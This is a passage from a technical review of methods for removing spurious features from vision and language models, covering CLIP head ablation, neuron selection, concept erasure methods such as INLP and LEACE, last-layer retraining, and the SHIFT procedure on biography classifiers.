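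Balasubramanian and colleagues report no comparison with random removals on Waterbirds, so it's unclear how much of the gain depended on the scores. They also rebuilt the dataset without background photographs that already contained birds, which makes their CLIP figures hard to compare with the earlier ones.

### Choosing heads from the model's mistakes

*Locate-Then-Correct*, the method in *Debiasing CLIP*, does not rely on labels for heads and uses only mismatched images, where the bird and the background suggest opposite answers. If CLIP gets such an image wrong, the background heads probably influenced the answer most, and if it gets the image right, the bird heads probably did.

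The method first calculates how far each head pushes the score towards one answer and away from the other. For each image it keeps only the head with the strongest push. V_NW is the list of how often each head comes first on the images CLIP gets wrong, as a share of those images, and V_NC is the same list for the images it gets right. The spurious heads are then those that stand out in

V_S = V_NW − V_NC,

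and reversing the subtraction gives the bird heads. Suppose head A comes first on 50% of the wrong images and 10% of the right ones, while head B comes first on 10% and 60%. A scores +40 points and is spurious, and B scores −50 and is a bird head. To exclude noise, the method ignores differences smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of heads that ever come first. (The paper's definitions conflict on whether the push on a misclassified image is towards the wrong answer or the right one. The reasoning needs the wrong one.)

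When the team ran the comparison on all images instead of only mismatched ones, the method confused attention heads in ViT-B that encode the bird with those that encode the spurious feature. The full procedure then reached 15% accuracy on the worst group instead of 73.3%.

Because the method counts only the strongest head, it can miss redundant ones. If two heads carry the same background signal and one is always slightly stronger, the method never finds the weaker one. In ViT-L, the search identified only one spurious head.

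After ablating the spurious heads, the method strengthens the bird heads. GPT-4o, a language model, lists visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, and the team turns each difference into a direction in CLIP's space. They then double the part of each bird head's output that lies along that direction. Their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds separate the two steps:

| Treatment | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
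|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Ablate heads chosen from TEXTSPAN labels | 62.3% | 61.8% | 58.7% |
| Ablate heads chosen by contrast | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Strengthen bird heads only | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Ablate and strengthen | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Ablate and strengthen random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

Using the contrast to choose which heads to remove worked no better than reading labels. The two methods were about equal in ViT-B and ViT-H, but the contrast was ten points worse in ViT-L, where it removed a single head. This would be expected if several heads in ViT-L carry the background signal. Most of the method's advantage over TEXTSPAN comes from strengthening the bird signal, which does not require finding every copy of the background signal.

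Two further tests support the team's claim that such heads encode the association between background and bird rather than the background itself. When the team repeated the search with the background as the answer to predict, a different head ranked highest. Ablating the heads from this second search damaged CLIP's ability to name the background much more than ablating the original heads did. Ablating the original heads also did little harm when CLIP had to name bird and background together, as in "A photo of a landbird on ocean".

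Redundancy could also explain these results. If other heads carry the same background information as the original heads, removing the original heads would do little harm to either task. Ablating the two sets together, or retraining a small classifier after each ablation, would help decide between these explanations.

### Forty-five animals and a thousand possible answers

CounterAnimal is a harder test because the model must choose among all 1,000 ImageNet categories. It contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal, divided into an easy set with common surroundings, such as a polar bear on snow, and a hard set with unusual ones, such as a polar bear on grass. *Debiasing CLIP* reused the spurious heads found on Waterbirds, so the test also shows whether an edit made for one task helps with another.

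| Accuracy on the hard set | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.8% | 66.1% | 72.7% |
| Heads chosen from TEXTSPAN labels, ablated | 52.6% | 62.5% | 71.4% |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 55.2% | 66.3% | 73.8% |

Removing the heads with location labels had raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in all three models. On CounterAnimal, it lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 points on the photographs it should have helped. Greenblatt predicted this kind of damage, which Waterbirds had concealed because its task is only to choose between two kinds of bird. The heads may have carried information about the animal, and they may also have carried scene information that is useful even when the scene is unusual. For example, a photograph with grass is still more likely to show a polar bear than a sofa or a ship.

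Locate-Then-Correct gained only 0.2 to 1.1 points, and the team doesn't separate the effects of ablation and strengthening here. The paper also reports the accuracy gap between the easy and hard sets, but adding each gap to the hard-set accuracy always gives the original model's accuracy on the easy set. The team therefore seems not to have retested the edited models on the easy photographs, so the results wouldn't show any damage there.

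### Whether single neurons carry the background

Neurons are smaller components than heads, so they might separate bird from background more cleanly. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on the final neurons of three pretrained networks in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023). They measured how strongly each pixel influences each neuron, then scored the neuron by subtracting the average influence of background pixels from that of bird pixels. They trained a linear classifier on only the highest-scoring neurons.

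ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which applies small pattern detectors across the image. Keeping only the best 100 of its 2,048 final neurons raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. RegNetY, another convolutional network, also improved, but DINOv2 got worse. DINOv2's neurons differed less in their scores.

Darbinyan and colleagues tested whether individual neurons matter by applying a random rotation to the representation, which preserves all its information but spreads each neuron's content over many others. Selecting neurons then worked much less well in both convolutional networks, so information about the background had been concentrated in particular neurons. The rotation made little difference in DINOv2 because this information was already largely spread across neurons.

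This is consistent with the ablation of ten components in DINOv2, which halved its small background gap. A head may specialise in background yet write to hundreds of output neurons that other heads also write to, so whether a feature looks concentrated depends on how one divides the network. For ResNet-50, the team also learned a new linear division from images labelled with both bird and background. A classifier that used only the part meant for the bird reached 78.7%, so the bird information was easier to separate than it had appeared when the team selected neurons.

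Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, report a similar contrast on medical images. In their collection of skin photographs, a coloured calibration patch appears beside nearly half the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. When they pasted patches into malignant test images, ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, classified only 37% as malignant.

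Their *neuron spurious score* measures how much of the image area that most influences a neuron is covered by the patch. They find this area by making a heatmap for each image and keeping the strongest regions, then average the share covered over 50 images. Some ResNet-18 neurons scored close to 0.8, but removing every neuron above 0.7 raised accuracy on the malignant images with patches by only three percentage points, from 37% to 40%.

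Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised it to 71%, but the average score of the neurons still in use barely changed (from 0.40 to 0.39) because the network had kept its patch neurons and combined them differently. A method that learned which parts to prune throughout the network reached 73% and reduced the average score to 0.18, but it removed about half of all neurons. Removal can therefore work, but here it required removing many more neurons than those that obviously respond to the patch.

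Le and colleagues also found a case in which pruning reduced accuracy. They guided the pruning with training images that left out benign cases with patches, so that connections needed for the patch would drop out. Accuracy on malignant images without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%, which suggests that some of those connections also helped to recognise cancer. Benign cases outnumbered malignant ones by four to one in the data that guided the pruning, so part of the fall could also be because the network became more likely to answer "benign". In vision transformers, the team found no clear set of patch neurons to remove.

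### A few neurons that matter for rare cases

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) seems to find the opposite of redundancy. In a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, the team switched off the one, two or three channels (sets of neurons that detect the same pattern) with the largest weights or gradients. The gradient measures how sensitive the errors on a group are to a channel's weights. Switching them off shifted accuracy by up to 11.96 percentage points on mismatched training images and by at most 2.15 on matched ones. The team infers that a few critical neurons memorise the rare cases.

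The largest shift is about 22 of roughly 180 landbirds on water. The network originally classified only 47.8% of this group correctly, so it had hardly memorised the group, and many of these images were probably near the decision boundary. It classified over 97% of the matched images correctly, and most of those were probably far from the boundary. If so, the same disturbance would change more answers in the mismatched groups even if the channels had no special connection with them. Comparing changes in scores rather than accuracy would test this explanation.

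Test accuracy stayed relatively stable when You and colleagues altered these channels, which they take as further evidence of memorisation. They also raised worst-group test accuracy by 16.9 points with a training method that compares the network with a copy in which 0.01% of the neurons are masked. But this method also gives more weight to examples that are hard for the network, so the gain doesn't show that the masked neurons caused the problem.

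Even if the claim is right, removing the critical neurons would not stop the network from using the background. Those neurons would hold the exceptions that the network memorized, not the background signal that makes those images exceptional.

### Several shortcuts at once

A shortcut is a rule based on a spurious feature. Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, so researchers can't use it to test how removing one shortcut affects another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, argue that real images usually contain several. They built a benchmark called UrbanCars to test methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts, and found that suppressing one shortcut can increase reliance on another.

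The task in UrbanCars is to tell urban cars from country cars in images that combine a car, a background and a second object. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), the background and the object each match the car in 95% of the 8,000 training images, independently of one another. Both match in about 90% of the images, and neither does in 0.25%, or about 20 images. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained the same kind of network on both Waterbirds and UrbanCars in the ordinary way. Its accuracy on the worst group was 74.1% for Waterbirds and 20.0% for UrbanCars.

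Alavi also offers a simple account of why suppressing a shortcut can do harm. In his linear model, the score of an image is

M = core + (shortcuts that agree with the right answer) − (shortcuts that disagree),

where each term is the strength of that feature's evidence, and the answer is right when M is positive. Removing a shortcut of strength s from an image on which it agreed lowers M by s. The answer therefore changes from right to wrong exactly when M was positive but no greater than s.

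Take an invented classifier in which the car supplies 1.0 unit of evidence, the background 1.5 and the object 1.0. For an urban car, the scores are:

| Background | Object | Original | Object evidence removed | Both shortcuts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | Urban | +3.5 | +2.5 | +1.0 |
| Urban | Country | +1.5 | +2.5 | +1.0 |
| Country | Urban | +0.5 | −0.5 (wrong) | +1.0 |
| Country | Country | −1.5 (wrong) | −0.5 (wrong) | +1.0 |

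Removing the object evidence makes the classifier fail on an urban car with a country background and an urban object, because the object had been cancelling part of the background's effect. The background still supplies 1.5 units, but the background gap is larger, so an observer might wrongly conclude that the classifier now relies more on the background. The lowest score improves from −1.5 to −0.5, although the classifier still gets that case wrong.

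Alavi tested this on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. He suppressed shortcuts by retraining on images with those shortcuts randomised. Randomising the background lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy on images where only the background was misleading from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomised, 85.8% with the watermark randomised, and 98.2% with both randomised.

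These experiments changed the training images instead of ablating components. The direct contributions in a transformer also add up to a score, so removing location heads should have the same side effect wherever location had been offsetting another misleading feature. A head-removal test on UrbanCars could check this if it reported results for all eight combinations of car, background and object.

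The search can also miss shortcuts when a network uses several at once. Alavi trained a network to tell cats from dogs in images with eight artificial shortcuts. Changing one shortcut rarely changed the answer, because the other seven outweighed it. A test based only on changed answers found none of the eight in three of five training runs, while a test based on changes in the score found all eight in every run.

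## Erasing a concept's direction instead of the parts that carry it

Anyone who chooses heads or neurons to remove may miss others that hold the same information. Concept erasure avoids this choice by changing a representation (the vector of numbers at one point in the network) so that a specified kind of classifier can no longer detect a given concept in it, whichever components put the concept there. Greenblatt suggested that one such method, LEACE, might work as well as removing heads from CLIP.

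### From repeated projection to LEACE

The best-known erasure methods work against linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the vector's entries and add a constant. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept, for example water or land, from the vector x. Call its list of weights w.
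2. Subtract from every vector its part along w, which gives x′ = x − w(w·x)/(w·w). The classifier now gives every image the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, and repeat until none does better than chance.

The repetition is necessary because several directions may each partly predict the concept, but each round removes at least one dimension from the representation. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, along the line joining the averages of the two groups, protected about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the representation less. A third method, RLACE, trains a linear predictor to recover the concept and a linear transformation of limited size to prevent this, according to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026).

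*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that if images with water in the background have the same average vector as images with land, no linear predictor of the background has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. If the averages differ, some linear predictor does better. This holds for convex losses, which include those normally used to train classifiers. With a convex loss, a linear predictor can do no better on a group of images than it would if every image had the group's average vector. When the two averages are equal, all the images would then have the same vector, so the predictor could only make a constant guess.

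LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible, measured by the mean squared distance. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average of all vectors. The matrix W "whitens" the data, which means that it gives every direction the same variance and removes correlations between directions. P then keeps only the part of the whitened data that varies with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For a concept with two values, P keeps a single direction. If the covariance matrix Σ is invertible, the formula then simplifies to

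r(x) = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d],

where d is the difference between the two group averages. The fraction is a linear estimate of the concept, and LEACE subtracts that amount along d. INLP measures and subtracts along the same direction, while LEACE generally uses different directions for the two steps.

Because x in a transformer is a running sum, the difference d is the sum of the differences that each component contributes. LEACE brings this total to zero, and the editor doesn't need to know the separate terms. In the invented classifier, it would remove the signal from all five background heads, including the three the editor did not recognise. If the editor applies it to the network's final vector, no later component can compensate for the loss.

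LEACE also removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. Belrose and colleagues erased information about 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT, an early language model. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

### A two-dimensional example

Belrose and colleagues give an example with four points, which can stand for the four Waterbirds groups. The bird value is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background value is +1 for water and −1 for land. All four combinations are equally common. The first component carries only the bird value, and the second carries the sum of the two values.

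| Image | Original | Second component ablated | One round of INLP | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| Waterbird on land | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| Landbird on water | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, −1) |
| Landbird on land | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, −1) |

Ablating the second component removes the background, but it also discards that component's copy of the bird. LEACE estimates the background as the second number minus the first and subtracts the result from the second number only. This removes the background and keeps both copies of the bird. The mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for the ablation.

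INLP starts from the same estimate, which is also the widest-margin classifier's direction, but subtracts along that direction. This spreads half of the background signal into each number. A linear classifier can still get three of the four backgrounds right by answering "water" only when the value is above 1. A second round would remove the only remaining direction, along with the information about the bird.

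### When the background predicts the bird

In that example, the bird and the background are independent. In the data from which a network learns a shortcut, they are correlated, which causes a problem for methods that train a classifier (a probe) to detect the concept. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) analyse a case that should be easy, where the network stores the concept and the main task in separate numbers and the concept's numbers are enough to predict the concept perfectly. They prove that the probe may still use the task's numbers.

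Their proof concerns the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Suppose faint backgrounds score ±1 and clear ones ±3. The bird's number is always ±1, with the same sign as the background's number when the background is faint and the opposite sign when it is clear. A probe that uses only the background's number classifies every background correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that adds the two numbers is also always correct, and its margin is about 1.4. Training that maximises the margin will therefore produce the probe that adds them. Logistic regression, the usual choice for a probe, tends towards the same solution on separable data if it runs long enough.

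INLP then removes the direction of the sum. A waterbird in front of faint water, at (1, 1), moves to (0, 0) and loses its bird signal. A waterbird in front of clear land, at (1, −3), moves to (2, −2). The edit makes the bird's number depend on the background. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds of INLP can't undo this first mistake and that enough rounds can destroy everything in the representation.

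To test this on real networks, they trained a classifier on data in which the concept never varied, so they knew it did not use the concept. They then froze the classifier and applied INLP to its representation. Correct removal should have left its accuracy unchanged. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect whether a sentence contained a number word, and the concept was the sentence's length. INLP eventually reduced its accuracy to 50%, and accuracy fell faster when length and number words were more strongly correlated in the data used for INLP.

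The same happened with real text. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs. The task was to detect contradictions, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". INLP reduced the classifier to guessing at every tested level of correlation except zero. On two sets of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60% under the same conditions.

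Stopping INLP early is not a safe remedy. When the synthetic labels agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop at the seventh round, when the usual stopping rule would end the process. By then, changing a sentence's length changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier had ignored length. A common way to test whether a model uses a concept is to erase the concept and look for a drop in performance. These results also undermine that test, because performance dropped even though the model had not used the concept.

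### Why the common groups suffer

Kumar and colleagues wrote before LEACE existed, and LEACE needs no trained probe. It still has a related problem with correlated data, because of what it guarantees. Suppose that a network stores the bird in one number and the background in another, each as +1 or −1, and that they match in 90% of images. The average bird number is then +0.8 on water and −0.8 on land. LEACE has to make these averages equal. It sets the background's number to zero and replaces the bird's number with

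bird − 0.8 × background.

A waterbird on water now scores +0.2 and a landbird on land −0.2, while the two rare combinations score +1.8 and −1.8. All four signs are still correct, but a little noise would cause many errors in the common groups. Water now counts as evidence for a landbird. No other linear edit with the same guarantee would do better in this example, because any weighted sum of the two numbers that is uncorrelated with the background must be a multiple of this score. A perfect bird detector would violate the guarantee, because the type of bird predicts the background correctly 90% of the time.

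Holstege, Wouters and colleagues found this pattern on Waterbirds in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2024). They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on versions of the dataset that varied in how often bird and background matched, erased the background from its final representation and trained a new linear classifier on what remained. The table gives accuracies on balanced test images, averaged over five runs, for the version in which bird and background matched in 90% of the training images. The last column averages the background gap over the two kinds of bird.

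| Method | Common groups | Rare groups | Worst group | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 98.4%, 92.0% | 77.5%, 72.9% | 72.4% | +20.0 |
| INLP | 71.8%, 79.7% | 89.8%, 92.7% | 71.8% | −15.5 |
| LEACE | 61.1%, 78.6% | 91.1%, 95.4% | 61.1% | −23.4 |
| RLACE | 57.4%, 75.5% | 92.9%, 96.1% | 57.4% | −28.1 |
| Joint subspace estimation | 91.9%, 88.8% | 89.6%, 89.6% | 87.8% | +0.7 |

After LEACE, the background affected accuracy slightly more than before, but in the opposite direction. LEACE lowered the worst group's accuracy when bird and background matched at least 70% of the time. When they matched half the time, the worst group's accuracy was 87.6% with LEACE and 87.3% without it, and it was still slightly higher with LEACE when they matched 60% of the time.

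Joint subspace estimation, the team's own method, trains two linear classifiers together, one for the background and one for the bird, and requires their directions to be perpendicular. It removes a direction only if statistical tests show that the direction predicts the background better than chance and better than it predicts the bird. Preserving information about the bird means losing LEACE's guarantee, because a classifier can still use that information to predict the background. The method needs labels for both the background and the bird, and it assumes that the network stores them in perpendicular directions.

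This assumption may explain why joint subspace estimation had no advantage over LEACE on text. Holstege and colleagues tested a BERT model on MultiNLI sentences, with added exclamation marks as the shortcut. At the same 90% correlation, LEACE raised worst-group accuracy from 49.7% to 67.6%, while joint subspace estimation raised it to 63.4%. The team suspects that fine-tuning BERT made the two concepts overlap. On CelebA, a benchmark of celebrity faces in which hair colour is correlated with sex, LEACE raised worst-group accuracy by only four points (from 55.3% to 59.6%), while joint subspace estimation raised it by 19. LEACE therefore doesn't always lower worst-group accuracy, although on CelebA too it made the formerly common groups the worst ones.

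Later methods change the requirement. SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label. SPLINCE would not help in the two-number example, because it would still leave a multiple of bird − 0.8 × background. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts LEACE's requirement with one that applies within each class of the main task. For Waterbirds, the averages on water and land would have to be equal among waterbirds, and separately among landbirds. An unchanged bird number meets that requirement, but checking it requires labels for both the bird and the background.

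### What nonlinear classifiers and later layers can recover

LEACE's guarantee applies to data like that used to fit it. In the two-number example, bird − 0.8 × background is uncorrelated with the background when bird and background match in 90% of images. In a balanced set of images, a linear classifier could again predict the background from that combination. In Holstege and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, LEACE stopped linear classifiers from predicting the unwanted label, but the feature behind that label could still be partly reconstructed on test data without the correlation.

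The guarantee also covers only expected loss, not accuracy. Suppose that after erasure the images with water have the values −1, −1 and 2 along some direction, and those with land have 0, 0 and 0. Both averages are zero, so logistic regression learns nothing. Yet a cut-off at −0.5 classifies five of the six correctly, and a nonlinear rule that checks whether the value differs from zero classifies all six. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that measures based on ranking can also detect a difference between groups with equal averages.

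Whether such remnants matter depends on what the network does with the vector next. CLIP chooses between "waterbird" and "landbird" using a weighted sum of its final vector, so it cannot apply the nonlinear rule. Erasure in the middle of a network is less secure because later layers include nonlinear MLPs. In an image transformer, the patch vectors may also encode the background, so if someone erased it only from the class token, an attention head in the next layer could copy it back.

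*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to remove nonlinear information by projecting along the gradients of a neural network trained to detect the concept. Belrose and colleagues note that earlier nonlinear methods protected well only against the kind of classifier used to fit them. Guaranteeing protection against every nonlinear classifier is probably impossible. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no feasible edit can stop a general nonlinear adversary without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

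Concept scrubbing extends the erasure to later layers by applying LEACE at every layer in turn. An edit at one layer changes what all the following layers receive, so the method fits the first edit, runs the edited vectors through the next layer, fits the second edit to the result, and so on. Edits fitted separately to the original network and then applied together might not erase the concept fully.

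The team tested scrubbing by erasing part-of-speech information from seven language models. They measured the average number of bits each model needed to encode a byte of text, where fewer is better. For LLaMA-7B, the number rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. For the largest Pythia model, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 bits needed by a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Some loss was expected because grammar helps predict text, but a result this poor suggests that scrubbing also disturbed the model in other ways. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts, with checks on whether the model's behaviour changes as intended.

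### Changing only the read-out

Another approach leaves the background in the representation and changes how the last layer uses it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) freeze the rest of the network and retrain the last layer on a small set of images in which all the groups are equally common. The background does not help to predict the bird there, so retraining should not make the last layer rely on it. The method depends on ordinary training having already produced good features for the bird.

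Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change only one weight. They copy the network and train the copy's last layer to recognise the background. They then score each connection in that layer, using the size of its activations and gradients and how far these are specific to one class, and edit the highest-scoring connection in the original network. If w is the list of weights for a class and wⱼ is the weight to be edited, its new value is

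r · [−(‖w‖² − wⱼ² + 1)/wⱼ] + (1 − r) · wⱼ,

where r sets the strength of the edit. With r = 1, the new decision boundary is perpendicular to the old one.

The bracketed term always has the opposite sign to wⱼ, and it can be large. For example, if ‖w‖² = 1, wⱼ = 0.2 and r = 0.13, the weight changes from +0.2 to about −1.1. The neuron then pushes the answer strongly the other way instead of contributing nothing. This could explain how changing one weight can offset a feature that many neurons carry. If the neurons all respond to water together, a strong opposing contribution from one can cancel the rest. The cancellation would fail on an image that activates the others but not that one.

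Hakemi and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies, including the figures for last-layer retraining. MetaShift here means telling cats from dogs in unfamiliar surroundings.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.3% | 48.8% | 62.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| Single-weight edit | 93.2% | 84.9% | 78.3% |

On Waterbirds the two methods perform equally well within the reported uncertainty. Hakemi and colleagues say their method needs no group labels, which would be an advantage, but they choose r by tracking the accuracy of the worst group. For example, they consider the edit too strong when a different group becomes the worst. Checking this requires knowing which images belong to which group.

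Both methods leave the copies of the background in place, just as retraining the last layer left the patch neurons in the skin-cancer network. Retraining the last layer on the original, unbalanced images would therefore probably bring the shortcut back. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

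### LEACE and head removal on CLIP

These accuracies can't be compared with the 72.9% that Gandelsman and colleagues reached by removing heads from CLIP ViT-L. Hakemi and colleagues and Holstege and colleagues used ResNet-50 networks trained on Waterbirds labels, which started with worst-group accuracies of 72% to 75%. CLIP wasn't trained on the task, used a classifier built from two text descriptions, and started at 47.7%. Last-layer retraining also uses labelled, balanced images, whereas the head removal relied on descriptions of the heads.

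Testing Greenblatt's suggestion requires a comparison on the same model, which none of these studies provides. Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on language models, and Holstege and colleagues tested it on ResNet-50 and BERT. A fair test would fit LEACE to CLIP's final vectors, using images in which each kind of bird appears equally often on water and land, and then measure the background gap on new images.

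On the images used to fit it, LEACE would make CLIP's average score the same for both backgrounds, which removing the heads did not do. LEACE could still leave a gap between backgrounds within each kind of bird if a water background raised landbirds' scores and lowered waterbirds' scores by the same amount. This is plausible if CLIP's heads encode combinations of bird and background, as *Debiasing CLIP* argues.

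## Removing gender features chosen by a person from a profession classifier

Marks, who had cited the CLIP edit in his discussion with Greenblatt, later tried the idea on language models, using SAE features instead of attention heads. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to recognise people's professions, then ablated the features that a person judged irrelevant to that task. They credit Gandelsman and colleagues with the inspiration and thank Greenblatt, among others, for discussing ideas that led to the experiment.

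### Biographies in which gender gives away the profession

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a dataset that records each person's occupation and gender. The team's training set contains only male professors and female nurses, while their test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Unlike the Waterbirds training set, the biography training set has no mismatched examples, so a classifier that uses only gender makes no mistakes on it.

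Most of the remedies that work on Waterbirds can't be applied with only this data, because gender and profession are perfectly correlated in it. Last-layer retraining needs examples that break this correlation, such as female professors. LEACE would erase profession along with gender, because "male" and "professor" are the same label here.

Marks and colleagues chose this extreme case because they expect it to arise elsewhere. If people train a model on their own approval, and approval coincides with good behaviour on every example they can check, they can't tell from the labels which of the two the model has learned. Marks had raised the same problem about distinguishing "X is true" from "humans believe X".

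The team ran each biography through Pythia-70M, averaged one layer's activations over all the tokens, and trained a linear classifier on the result. The 2025 version of *Sparse Feature Circuits* adds Google's much larger Gemma-2-2B. Classifiers trained on many of Gemma's layers did equally well on the training data, so the team picked the layer whose classifier did worst on the balanced set, to leave the most room for improvement.

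### The SHIFT procedure

The method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature affects the classifier on the training biographies, and list those with the largest effects.
2. Have a person inspect each listed feature and judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Zero-ablate the irrelevant ones.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased biographies, with the ablations in place.

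The effect of a feature a on a biography x is

effect = m(x with a set to 0) − m(x),

where m is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right answer. Measuring this separately for every feature would take far too long. Pythia-70M has 19 SAEs in this experiment, with more than 30,000 features each. The team therefore estimated the effect from the gradient, which measures how fast m changes as the feature changes. If m falls by 0.3 for each unit of a feature whose value is 2, setting the feature to zero should raise m by about 0.6. To improve the estimate, they averaged the gradient over ten points between the feature's actual value and zero.

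This produced a list of 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. The person judged each feature by the passages on which it was most active and the words it made more likely. One Pythia feature was active on female-related words in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so the person rejected it. The person kept another that was active on "RN" (registered nurse) and "nurse". In all, the person rejected 55 of the 67 Pythia features and 43 of the 46 Gemma features.

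In SHIFT, a person therefore judges features by appearance only after a measurement has shortlisted them. CLIP's annotators had to assign a role to every late head, including heads that might not matter for birds. SHIFT's list is much shorter, but it may leave out a feature whose effect is hidden because another feature has the same effect. Unlike the CLIP edit, SHIFT also ablates features inside the network, so later layers no longer receive the signal.

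Some material stays in the network without anyone judging it. An SAE reproduces its input imperfectly, and Pythia's SAEs missed between 1% and 17% of the variance, depending on the location. The team left this remainder in place, and in Gemma they also left features that are active mainly on the start-of-text marker. Those features can have large effects, but nobody could interpret them.

### Results on balanced biographies

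In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer would be right if "professor" meant "man" and "nurse" meant "woman". A classifier that ignores gender should score 50%.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
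| Random features ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| Features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
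| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

When the four groups are the same size, the accuracy gap between people who fit the training pattern and people who don't is twice the amount by which gender accuracy exceeds 50%. SHIFT reduced this gap from about 75 points to 8 in Pythia and from about 64 to 3 in Gemma. The CLIP edit only halved the corresponding gap between backgrounds.

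The concept bottleneck is the only rival method that, like SHIFT, needs no balanced labels. It keeps chosen concepts instead of removing unwanted ones. The team chose twenty keywords, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", described each biography by its similarity to each keyword, and trained a classifier on those twenty numbers. In Gemma, this did far better than SHIFT did without retraining. However, someone must know in advance which concepts matter for the task, whereas SHIFT can help people find unwanted features that nobody had thought of.

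It is hard to tell from these figures how much the person's judgement contributed. Marks and colleagues compare the person's selection with one made using gender labels from the balanced set, and conclude that the person chose the best features or nearly the best. But both selections took 55 features from the same list of 67, so they must have shared at least 43. In Gemma they shared at least 40 of 43. Ablating random features made almost no difference, but those features apparently came from the whole dictionary rather than the list, so this tests the ranking and not the person's judgement. Ablating a random 55 of the 67 would be a better control.

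The accuracies reported for the label-chosen Pythia features are also inconsistent. Given their profession and gender accuracies, no group can score below about 68%, but the reported worst-group accuracy is 62.9%. SHIFT's apparent 13-point advantage over those features is therefore doubtful.

### Why neurons made poor units

The team also planned to run the whole procedure on neurons, which they defined as single entries of an activation vector. They gave up because the person inspecting the neurons could make sense of almost none of them. One, for example, was active on the beginnings and ends of sentences and on words containing capitals or numbers. Volunteers from a machine-learning community rated how interpretable the units were from 0 to 100. The SAE features that mattered most for the biographies averaged 81.5, and the corresponding neurons averaged 36.0.

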